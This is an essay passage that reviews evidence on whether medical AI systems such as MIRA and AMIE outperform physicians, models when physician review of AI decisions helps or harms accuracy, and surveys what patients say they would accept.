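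Nature also published the referees' criticisms of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* and the team's replies. In the replies, Kather (2026) explains that the team added the four specialists, who had 7 to 11 years' experience, after referees objected that most of the original physicians were still in training. MIRA still did better. The referees also exposed a flaw in the scoring. At first the team reported that MIRA had matched 94.6% of patients' existing medicines and the physicians only 5.1%. But some physicians had written "continue home medications", as they would in a real emergency department, and received no credit. The team later counted that phrase as a full match, and Kather writes that MIRA remained more reliable on the task.

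One referee's objection remained after every revision. The program playing the patient drew on summaries that hospital staff had written after the diagnosis was known, so it behaved like a "perfect historian". A real patient may forget when his pain began or not mention tablets he bought from a friend. The team also left out records with incomplete evidence, including some pneumonia cases whose X-rays were missing from the database. These choices make scoring possible, but they remove some of the cases in which a physician's judgement might matter most.

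MIRA also ordered more blood tests than the physicians did, requesting 51.1% of those in the original records, compared with about 28% to 35% for the physicians. The referee wrote that an agent which gains accuracy only by ordering more tests is "just expensive". Ferber's team showed that the excess did not extend to scans, which is reassuring about radiation. But even a cheap blood test can give a false alarm that leads to a scan, and the simulation didn't follow patients long enough to count such cases.

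Reviewers who did not know whose recommendations they were reading found no dangerous drug interactions, and MIRA did not miss any patient who needed admission. However, it recommended care that deviated from best practice for a small share of patients. The models behind it may also have seen the public database in training, in which case its accuracy on new cases would probably be lower than 87.8%. Jakob Kather, who led the team, compares such systems to an aeroplane's autopilot and says that ultimate responsibility will always remain with physicians. This is his view of how hospitals should use MIRA, and the accuracy results neither support nor contradict it.

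Nature's other study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, tested AMIE, a Google system that manages patients over several visits. It compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 invented cases, with actors playing the patients by text chat. AMIE's plan at the first visit was appropriate in 95% of cases and the physicians' in 72%. In its summary, Google describes AMIE as equal to the physicians in overall management reasoning and ahead of them on precision and on following guidelines.

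Those advantages partly reflect the study's design. The researchers wrote the cases to fit British clinical guidelines, and AMIE consulted guidelines as it worked. Julie Jacko of the University of Edinburgh, who was not involved, said that many of its gains were in the "precision and completeness of plans" and did not show clear differences in clinical correctness. A physician could lose marks for a plan that was correct but less detailed, although detail has some value, since a patient who knows exactly which dose to take and when to come back is less likely to make a mistake. The physicians also had to type, and could not hear patients' voices or examine them by touch. AMIE's developers do not consider it ready for real care.

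### Where physicians did better

Skin cancer diagnosis was one of the first fields in which AI seemed to match specialists. A 2026 study in JAMA Dermatology by Anriot and colleagues tested whether it does so on a more realistic range of skin lesions. The study included 652 physicians and 1,117 standardised cases between March 2023 and August 2025, according to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*. Physicians and AI sorted each lesion into one of nine categories.

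In a study of skin cancer diagnosis, experts with more than ten years' experience were right 74.2% of the time and the best AI 72.2%, according to the abstract reproduced by Institut national du cancer (2026), the French cancer institute. The AI matched physicians with three to ten years' experience and beat those with less than three. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports an average of 65.9% for all physicians. The experts' small lead supports keeping the decision with experienced dermatologists, but the study gives little support to reserving it for physicians in general. Many patients can't see a dermatologist with that much experience. However, if a hospital gave the AI every case it handles better than novices do, novices would lose the practice they need to become experts.

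The AI did better when the only question was whether a lesion was malignant. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmless lesions cleared and the share of cancers caught, was 82%. But it cleared 94% of harmless lesions, which implies that it caught only about 70% of the cancers. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that clinicians accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. The AI's score is less favourable than it sounds because balanced accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, while a patient would probably prefer an unnecessary biopsy to an untreated melanoma.

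Physicians also did better in a simulation by Google DeepMind, which had an interest in the opposite result. Its "AI co-clinician" talked to patients by live audio and video. Ten physicians played the patients in 20 scenarios, over 120 visits. The system could correct a patient's inhaler technique and guide a patient through a shoulder examination, but The Decoder reports that experienced physicians outperformed it, especially at noticing warning signs and conducting physical examinations. Tests based on written notes don't measure these skills, because someone has already used them to produce the notes.

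Radiology is another partial exception, although reading images was expected to be the first technical work physicians would lose. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the JAMA viewpoint that predicts better care from AI alone excludes radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

Cost could also favour physicians. Xi (2026) found in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals recommended by language models cost 3.2 times as much as those recommended by physicians. Microsoft's system was cheaper than physicians, but it had a set budget. The difference suggests that overspending may depend on how a system is designed. A hospital should check an AI's costs as well as its diagnoses before letting it order tests.

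### Trials in real patients

Few trials have measured whether AI improves patients' health. One of the largest to use a language model took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who are clinicians but not physicians. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI advice in the electronic record, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

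The AI improved the quality of the officers' notes and recommendations but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes, according to University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treatment failures were rare (102 among the 4,693 patients in one group), so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Many people also recover from a cough or a stomach upset whatever the clinician writes. Better plans may not produce healthier patients, which is a reason for caution about every study that scores plans. The trial tested advice to a clinician, so it cannot show what would happen if the AI decided alone.

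A 2023 trial came closer to autonomous AI, but on a much narrower task. Patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice program at home to adjust their insulin. They reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, while patients whose physicians adjusted the dose took more than 56 days, Medical Economics reports. The trial had only 32 participants, and reaching the best dose is a step towards better health but doesn't prove that health improved. The AI succeeded because patients measure their blood sugar every day, the program has a target number, and physicians can't phone them every morning.

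The largest trial, Sweden's MASAI, enrolled more than 100,000 women in breast screening. In one group, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk scans while two read the others. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan, as is normal. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings, a sign of what screening had missed, were no more common with AI. This is good evidence that AI can replace one of the two radiologists on low-risk scans, but not that it can replace both, because at least one radiologist still read every scan.

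None of the three trials let an AI diagnose and treat patients across the range of problems a physician sees. Google has launched a nationwide study of AI in real-world virtual care, which may begin to fill that gap.

### Results from models already replaced

All the large head-to-head studies used models that their developers have since replaced. Brodeur and colleagues tested o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. MIRA runs on GPT-4o and a preview of o1, and AMIE on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Developers usually release newer models in the time a careful study takes to recruit physicians, score the cases and pass peer review.

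Newer models would probably do better on similar written tests. Google's researchers found that AMIE's design, in which one program talks to the patient while another checks guidelines, greatly improved the results of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The design barely improved the results of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, because that model already did well without it. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 already scored about as well as the full AMIE system on the RxQA medication questions.

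Google has since published higher scores. Its co-clinician answered 73.3% of the RxQA questions correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with web search, answered 72.7%, compared with 61.3% for physicians using reference books. When physicians compared answers to 98 primary care questions without knowing their source, they preferred the co-clinician to GPT-5.4 by 63 to 30. These figures come from Google's own comparison of its product with a competitor's, and GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's newest model. The same co-clinician did worse than experienced physicians in the video visits, so progress on written questions has not yet removed their advantage in seeing patients.

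A hospital choosing among new models has evidence only about older ones. A newer model probably knows more medicine, but its developer may also have changed how readily it orders tests or how it responds when a patient leaves something out.

| Task | Best evidence | Who did better | How close to practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses from emergency notes | Brodeur and colleagues, 76 patients | AI, most clearly at triage | Real records, but no contact with patients and no treatment decisions |
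| Diagnose one of eight acute conditions | MIRA, 311 cases | AI | Real records, with a program playing the patient |
| Plan care over several visits | AMIE, 100 cases | Equal overall; AI more precise | Actors using text chat |
| Sort skin lesions into nine categories | Anriot and colleagues, 1,117 cases | The most experienced dermatologists, narrowly | Standardised cases with a realistic range of lesions |
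| Conduct a video consultation | Google DeepMind, 120 visits | Experienced physicians | Physicians acting as patients |
| Choose tests and referrals at low cost | Xi, 200 cases; Microsoft, 56 cases | Physicians in the former, AI with a budget in the latter | Case comparisons, with estimated costs |
| Adjust insulin doses | 2023 trial, 32 patients | AI | Real patients at home |
| Prevent treatment failure in primary care | Kenyan trial, 9,691 patients | No clear difference between clinicians with and without AI | Real patients in ordinary clinics |
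| Read screening mammograms | MASAI, more than 100,000 women | Radiologists with AI | Real patients in a national screening programme |

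## Testing whether a physician's review improves the decision

Most of the studies so far compare physicians with AI. A hospital that wants to keep physicians in charge would instead have them check what the AI proposes. This check can make a decision worse, because a physician may replace a correct proposal with a wrong one. The hospital therefore needs to know how often physicians do that and how often they catch the AI's mistakes.

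### When review helps

Let *a* be the probability that the AI's proposed decision is right. The physician corrects a share *c* of its wrong decisions and spoils a share *f* of its right ones. After her review, the proportion of correct decisions is:

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first term is the right decisions she leaves alone, and the second is the wrong ones she corrects. Review improves accuracy only if the errors she removes, (1 − *a*)*c*, outnumber the errors she adds, *af*, which happens when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *f*).

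Suppose the physician corrects 40% of the AI's errors and changes 5% of its right decisions to wrong ones. The threshold is then 0.40/0.45, or 0.889. The table applies these rates to 10,000 patients.

| AI's accuracy before review | Errors she corrects | Right decisions she spoils | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 400 | 84% |
| 88.9% | 444 | 444 | 88.9% |
| 95% | 200 | 475 | 92.25% |
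| 99.9% | 4 | 500 | 94.9% |

When the AI is right 95% of the time, the physician saves 200 patients from its mistakes but wrongly overrules it for 475 others, so the group as a whole is worse off. Her colleagues may remember the 200 and never find out that the AI was right about the 475.

If a physician changes one in 20 of the AI's right decisions to wrong ones, the final accuracy stays at 95% or below, however good the AI becomes. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes the bioethicist as saying that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, physicians who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. For review to help at that level, a physician who corrects 40% of the AI's errors could change no more than about one in 2,500 of its right decisions to wrong ones.

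A physician can improve an AI's decisions even if she is less accurate than the AI. If she would be right 75% of the time on her own, her review could still raise the AI's accuracy from 80% to 84%, as long as she can tell which of its answers look wrong. She might know nothing about a rare drug interaction but notice that the AI has the wrong patient's blood results.

A hospital can't measure *c* and *f* once and assume they will hold for the next model. As an AI improves, its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, which would lower *c*. Physicians may also come to trust it and override it less, which would lower *f* and perhaps *c*.

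### Errors that do more harm than others

The formula counts every error equally. Suppose the AI decides which patients with chest pain can go home, and it is right 95% of the time. In the 200 errors that the physician corrects, the AI would have sent home a patient with a heart attack. In the 475 errors that she adds, she keeps a healthy person in hospital overnight unnecessarily. Most patients would want her to review the decisions, even though her review makes them less accurate overall.

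To allow for this, a hospital can multiply each side of the comparison by the average harm of the errors on that side. In this example, review reduces total harm if the errors the physician corrects are, on average, more than about 2.4 times (475/200) as harmful as the ones she adds. If they are ten times as harmful, review is worth having until the AI's accuracy reaches 98.8%, instead of 88.9%.

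In the skin cancer study by Anriot and colleagues, clinicians accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, a pattern that favours review. Weighting errors by their harm can also count against the physician. If a physician overrides the AI's advice to admit a woman whose heart attack feels like indigestion, that one error may outweigh dozens of unnecessary overnight stays the physician prevented. A hospital therefore has to record both the number and the kind of errors its physicians catch and make.

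### People and AI deciding together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a physician would. The paper reports the results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

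On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One of the experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, used an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. By the formula, participants must have replaced at least 5% of the AI's right answers with wrong ones on the hotel reviews, and corrected at least 63% of its errors on the birds. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

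That pattern is worrying for physician review. At least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine, but many of the others used students or online workers. Someone paid to judge hotel reviews has less training and less to lose than a physician who may face the patient's family. The experiments also dated from January 2020 to June 2023, before most research on large language models.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies, and found the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Some of the figures may be wrong, because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted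 the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step.

The new analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though it could not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. A hospital might do better if the AI read the scan and the physician discussed the options than if both did the same work.

Experiments can underestimate how well people would review decisions with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the studies behind the first meta-analysis and attributes its pessimistic result to designs that made too little allowance for human learning. A physician who never finds out which of her overrides were mistakes has no way to improve. Many emergency physicians are in that position because they rarely hear what happened to the patients they sent home.

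Evidence from medicine alone is slightly more favorable to physicians. Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 clinical studies and found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone, according to Medical Economics. That gives a hospital no accuracy-based reason to add the physician, but it doesn't show that adding one makes decisions less accurate. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* describes what appears to be the same review, in which AI often improved clinicians' performance but the pair rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

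Most of the 140 studies covered in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits from teamwork, which sounds more favourable. But a study can report a benefit because a physician with AI did better than a physician alone, even if the AI alone would have done better still. Most of the studies also measured short-term performance on a task rather than patients' health.

### The trial of 70 physicians

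In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, barely higher than the 74% for physicians without it, even though GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether a better-designed system would help physicians more.

Researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently, compare its conclusions with the physician's, and criticise both. Seventy US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six cases drawn from real patients. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The others answered first, using ordinary reference sources, and could revise their answers after reading the AI's. Graders scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the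 next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

Physicians averaged 75% with ordinary sources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The AI alone averaged 87% in the trial's results, though the abstract gives 90%. The difference between the AI alone and the physicians who used it was not statistically significant, but they may still have differed, since the figure for the AI alone came from only 30 responses to the same six cases.

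The cases and scoring were the same as in the earlier trial, so the redesign probably accounts for much of the improvement. But the physicians were different, and only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Even with the new design, they did not beat the AI alone, and when the AI went first, they spent more than ten minutes on each case.

When the AI gave its opinion second, the physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Most of the drops were one point, while 13 of the increases were three or four points. A hospital could have an AI review physicians' decisions in this way without giving up physician primacy.

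However, the AI seemed to copy the physicians when it saw their answers first, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to disregard those answers. Its own list then included all three of the physicians' diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. Such copying would make the AI's second opinion less valuable.

### Why physicians reject good advice and accept bad advice

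Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when people know it to be more accurate, raises *f*. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants used data from business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. They earned more for accurate forecasts and could choose to rely on a statistical model instead of a person. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They had also seen its mistakes, which they seemed to judge more harshly than a person's.

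Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found such aversion, and that it is strongest among experts, including physicians. But a physician may also override the AI because she noticed information that was unavailable to it, so an override doesn't prove aversion. Only the patient's later course can show whether she was right.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers *c*. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

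The inexperienced radiologists had a *c* of 0.20 and an *f* of 0.20, so their review would help only if the AI were right less than half the time. For the very experienced radiologists, the AI would have to be right less than about 72% of the time. The real thresholds may be higher, because the radiologists could lose marks for choosing a neighbouring grade that would make little difference to the patient. But the experiment suggests that a hospital shouldn't assume a *c* of 0.40 just because the reviewer is a specialist.

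Telling physicians to trust the AI more, or less, may not help, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of *c* to *f*. For example, a warning that AI makes mistakes could lead a physician to correct twice as many errors but also change twice as many right answers to wrong ones, which would leave the threshold unchanged. To raise it, she has to get better at telling the AI's wrong answers from its right ones.

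### The case for AI without physician review

In the August 2026 JAMA viewpoint *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler and two colleagues use evidence of this kind to answer Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco. Wachter predicted in a recent book that physicians aided by AI would provide the best care and that AI alone would be medicine's "economy class".

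They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They add that once AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together. If so, a physician who checks the AI's work at these tasks will tend to worsen patients' care. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows by 2030.

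Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in his son Neal's company, Curai Health. The family's financial interest is mixed, because Curai currently sells the combination of physicians and AI that the viewpoint predicts AI alone will surpass. In a later Khosla Ventures essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla discloses his investment in a primary care company where physicians supervise AI assistants. Such a company could presumably cut its costs if the law let the AI work alone.

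The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who often criticizes such conflicts of interest, replies that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. The conflict is a good reason to check the evidence but does not refute it. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Emanuel had long dismissed Vinod Khosla's predictions about AI as nonsense but began to reconsider after reading Wachter's manuscript.

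The viewpoint also lists caveats. Most of its evidence comes from simulations, and some recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better, for instance on cases with unusual features. Language models can still behave unpredictably when testers try to mislead them. Robots can't yet perform surgery or deliver babies on their own, so physicians would still be involved in many of the decisions.

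The claim that the combination does worse fairly summarizes the average experiment, but the viewpoint treats it too much like a general rule. Under the formula, a less accurate physician can improve a more accurate AI's answers. The viewpoint cites the 16-point gap between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it, but redesigning the AI's role closed most of that gap on the same cases. Still, neither trial found that physicians improved the AI's answers, which remains a problem for defenders of review.

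Chess offers some support for Emanuel's side. People working with computers once had an advantage over computers alone, but by 2017 human help no longer improved the computers' play. However, a chess program has complete information about the position, while a medical AI may lack relevant information about the patient.

### Cases that someone else prepared

According to TecnoAndroid, John Whyte of the AMA objected that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that some did not support the conclusion. Eric Topol called the claim "unproven" for a similar reason. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real care, but says that regulation, liability and payment rules are holding it back. He also points out that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his forecast covers the next four years.

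According to epocrates, he and his co-authors set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The evidence in their viewpoint is dated too, but newer models would probably do better, so age is a stronger reason to discount the studies AI lost than the ones it won. Nobody has measured how well physicians catch the newer models' mistakes, though, and the argument about review depends on that as much as on the AI's accuracy.

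The best argument for physicians may come from a comment below Prasad's post. In most studies, an expert has already gathered, checked and written up the facts, so they contain few errors for the physician to catch. Real records contain many. The commenter describes one that listed the same patient as pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening, and cites an experiment in which a single false detail misled leading models in 50% to 82% of their outputs. In ordinary care, then, the AI may be less accurate than in the studies, and the physician's *c* may be higher because she can ask the patient. Both differences favour review, but only if she has time to ask.

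It is less clear whether an AI can get the facts from patients directly. Critics cite an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when members of the public consulted it than when it read a written case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing somebody else's illness, in a reply that Wachter published on his site in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). In one scenario, the patient had the worst headache of their life, but a participant told the AI about a "bad headache". A person who really had that headache would probably describe it better. Still, many real patients play down their symptoms, and the man with chest pain whose wife says he never complains may be one of them.

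Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient by online chat and recommended treatment. The physician then saw the patient and could read the AI's recommendation. Judges rated the physicians' recommendations worse than the AI's. This study is closer to real practice than any of the diagnostic puzzles. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that most of the patients had simple respiratory or urinary complaints, and the judges knew which recommendations came from the AI. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. And if some physicians never read the AI's recommendation, their results are weak evidence about the effect of review.

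The viewpoint's claim about AI's accuracy therefore holds up well for written and simulated cases, and for some simple complaints in online urgent care. It is still a prediction for patients such as a confused 85-year-old with six illnesses and a contradictory record.

### Accuracy and good care

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji warns that studies of AI may repeat a mistake from earlier efforts to improve hospital care, since most score tasks like diagnosis and following guidelines. Hospitals often measure whether staff carry out a process, such as ordering a recommended test, because this is easier than measuring whether patients get better. When US hospitals tried to give pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours of arrival, some gave them to people who turned out not to have pneumonia. Ranji also cites the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved clinicians' written plans but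 did not reduce the rate of treatment failure.

Ranji's objection applies equally to physician review. Clinicians made the final decisions in the Kenyan trial, so it doesn't show that AI with a clinician works better than AI alone. Review is also a process, and no trial has yet shown that patients are healthier when a physician checks an AI's decisions than when nobody does. Ranji is right to demand such trials, but until there are results, physicians can't assume that their review helps patients.

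The AMA's reply relies more on what medicine is. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte denies that performing a diagnostic test is practising medicine, which he calls "an art". He also doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He may well be right about what patients want, but that doesn't answer the charge that a physician's overrides could lead to some patients' deaths.

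Wachter concedes more, accepting that AI given a well-prepared set of facts will often beat physicians at diagnosis and management, and that physicians who intervene may sometimes get in the way. But he thinks the viewpoint leaves out everything else physicians do, such as telling a patient that she is dying. He compares physicians to doormen, whom people expected automatic doors to replace. Luxury buildings still employ doormen to take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints.

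Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, and that physicians make a wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. They compare physician review to letting people drive cars with safety features when driverless cars would cause fewer deaths. The doorman comparison is also weak because the doorman kept his job but not his control of the door, which opens without him. A physician could likewise break bad news and help a family through it while the AI chooses the drug. She would keep her job and perhaps her standing, but not the final say on treatment. Prasad doubts that even the consoling requires a physician, since a nurse with a good bedside manner might do it better.

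A hospital doesn't have to make the same choice for every patient. In the urgent care study, the AI withheld advice in about a fifth of cases. Physicians could decide those cases and leave the rest to the AI, so they wouldn't change right answers to wrong ones where the AI is most accurate. They would then be dividing the cases with the AI instead of reviewing its decisions, and patients' safety would depend on whether the AI withholds advice when it is likely to be wrong.

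## Finding out what patients want

A hospital that lets an AI decide some cases alone also has to consider whether its patients would accept that. Most of the evidence is about stated preference, meaning what people say they would choose in a survey or a described scenario. Researchers measure it in three main ways, and the results vary so widely that legislators could cite them in support of almost any rule.

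### Three ways to ask

The simplest way to find out what patients want is to ask them. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. In it, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, and 30% said they would be comfortable. With a good sample, asking directly is the best way to find out how common an opinion is. But people can answer without giving anything up, so their answers are weak evidence of how much the opinion matters to them.

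A randomised vignette is a short description of a situation, written in several versions. Researchers randomly assign each participant a version, so a difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording, apart from random variation. Chen and Cui showed 1,762 US adults a doctor's profile. Some profiles did not mention AI, some said the doctor did not use it, and others described moderate or extensive use. People trusted the doctor less when the profile said she used AI. This is good evidence that mentioning AI can reduce trust in a physician, but it doesn't show whether better results would restore that trust.

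In a choice experiment, people choose between two imaginary services, each with a random mix of features. Researchers use thousands of these choices to work out how much each feature matters to people. Someone might have to give up a clinician's presence to get a more accurate AI. Choosing this way is closer to making a real decision than answering a survey question is, though participants don't experience the consequences of their choices.

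### How wording changes the answer

Three recent US surveys asked about roughly the same arrangement, in which an AI makes the diagnosis and a person can correct it. One is Pew's. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports another, in which the polling firm Gallup and the health organisation West Health surveyed 5,330 adults. The third, in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026), asked 524 adults which of several ways of reaching a complex diagnosis they would trust most.

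| Arrangement | Pew: open to it | Gallup: comfortable with it | Kirchberger: trust it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 3% | 9% | Not offered |
| AI first, and a human reviews or can override it | 47% | 56% | 7.8% |
| Physician first, then AI as a second opinion | Not asked | Not reported | 26.7% |
| Physician alone | 41% (not open to AI) | Not reported | 62.8% |

About half of the people in the larger surveys would accept an AI diagnosis that a human can correct, but fewer than one in twelve of Kirchberger's respondents picked it. Much of the difference probably comes from asking different questions, since people can accept an arrangement that is not their favourite. Kirchberger also used a convenience sample from a commercial panel, in which about two-thirds of respondents were men and only 4.4% were under 30.

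Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose. In December 2022, Pew asked 11,004 adults how they would feel if their provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. According to IT-Online's *Americans uncomfortable with AI in healthcare* (2023), 60% were uncomfortable and 39% comfortable. The share who were comfortable was nine points lower in 2026, but some or all of that difference may be people who would have said "comfortable" if they had had to choose. In 2026, 10% answered "not sure", whereas the two answers in 2022 add up to 99%. A poll of 1,007 adults in January 2026, run by the research firm SSRS for Ohio State University's medical centre, is better evidence of a real decline. It found 42% open to AI in their care, down from 52% when the survey first ran in 2024.

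People also answer differently about a particular tool than about AI in general. In surveys that researchers presented in December 2025, only 17% of respondents trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems, according to Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis* (2026). The same respondents were more positive about a tool that looks for signs of cervical cancer in images. The other 83% may include people who trust AI only slightly less than an expert. Only 20.9% of respondents had used ChatGPT, so the surveys may have been fairly old when they were presented. By April 2026, one in four US adults reported using AI for health information or advice, according to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026).

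Pew's 2022 survey shows a similar gap. CNN's *Most Americans are uncomfortable with artificial intelligence in health care, survey finds* (2023) reports that 65% thought AI could make skin cancer diagnosis more accurate, while 38% expected AI to improve patients' health in general.

Whether patients would accept AI managing their medicines depends largely on what the AI would do. Pew found 70% of respondents open to AI ordering prescription refills, mostly on condition that a human reviews them. But Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) found that 62.9% of 1,000 adults would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. A legislator asking whether the public would accept AI prescribing therefore has to specify whether the AI may change the dose.

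A journalist's summary can mislead even when the survey question was well worded. Of Pew's respondents, 41% rejected AI diagnosis altogether and another 47% would accept it only after human review, so 88% opposed AI diagnosing alone. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that 41% did not want AI to make a diagnosis on its own.

### Accuracy and a clinician's presence

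A well-known early experiment suggested that people resist medical AI even when it is as accurate as a physician. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered some students a free stress assessment by a physician and others one by a computer, and told both groups that their provider had the same past accuracy. Of the students offered a physician, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered a computer. The researchers traced the resistance to a belief that a machine would overlook what was unusual about the patient. In another experiment, the resistance disappeared when a physician made the decision with the AI's support.

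Longoni and her colleagues held accuracy equal to isolate people's reluctance to use the machine, so they could not show how much of that reluctance would remain if the machine were more accurate. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues varied accuracy in a choice experiment with 3,000 US adults (*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Participants imagined having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a clinic would photograph it, and an AI would make an initial diagnosis. Each person chose between two such visits six times.

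| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
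| AI trained on data that represent the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration | No approval | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 points |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most. This holds across the full range they tested, but that range starts with an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few hospitals would knowingly buy. Improving an AI from as good as a general practitioner to better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, while having a clinician present adds 18.4. On these figures, a hospital whose AI is already as good as a general practitioner would attract more patients by adding a clinician than by buying a better model.

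Each figure is an average over all the other features, so it can't show whether patients care less about the clinician once the AI outperforms specialists, which is what a hospital would most like to know as models improve. All the visits involved AI and cost the same, so nobody could refuse AI or pay extra for a clinician. People might also choose differently about a breast lump than about a rash.

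The same problem with ranges affects most choice experiments. Researchers commonly rank features by relative importance. If *u* is the value that people place on one version of a feature, the relative importance of feature *k* is:

(max *u*ₖ − min *u*ₖ) / Σⱼ (max *u*ⱼ − min *u*ⱼ)

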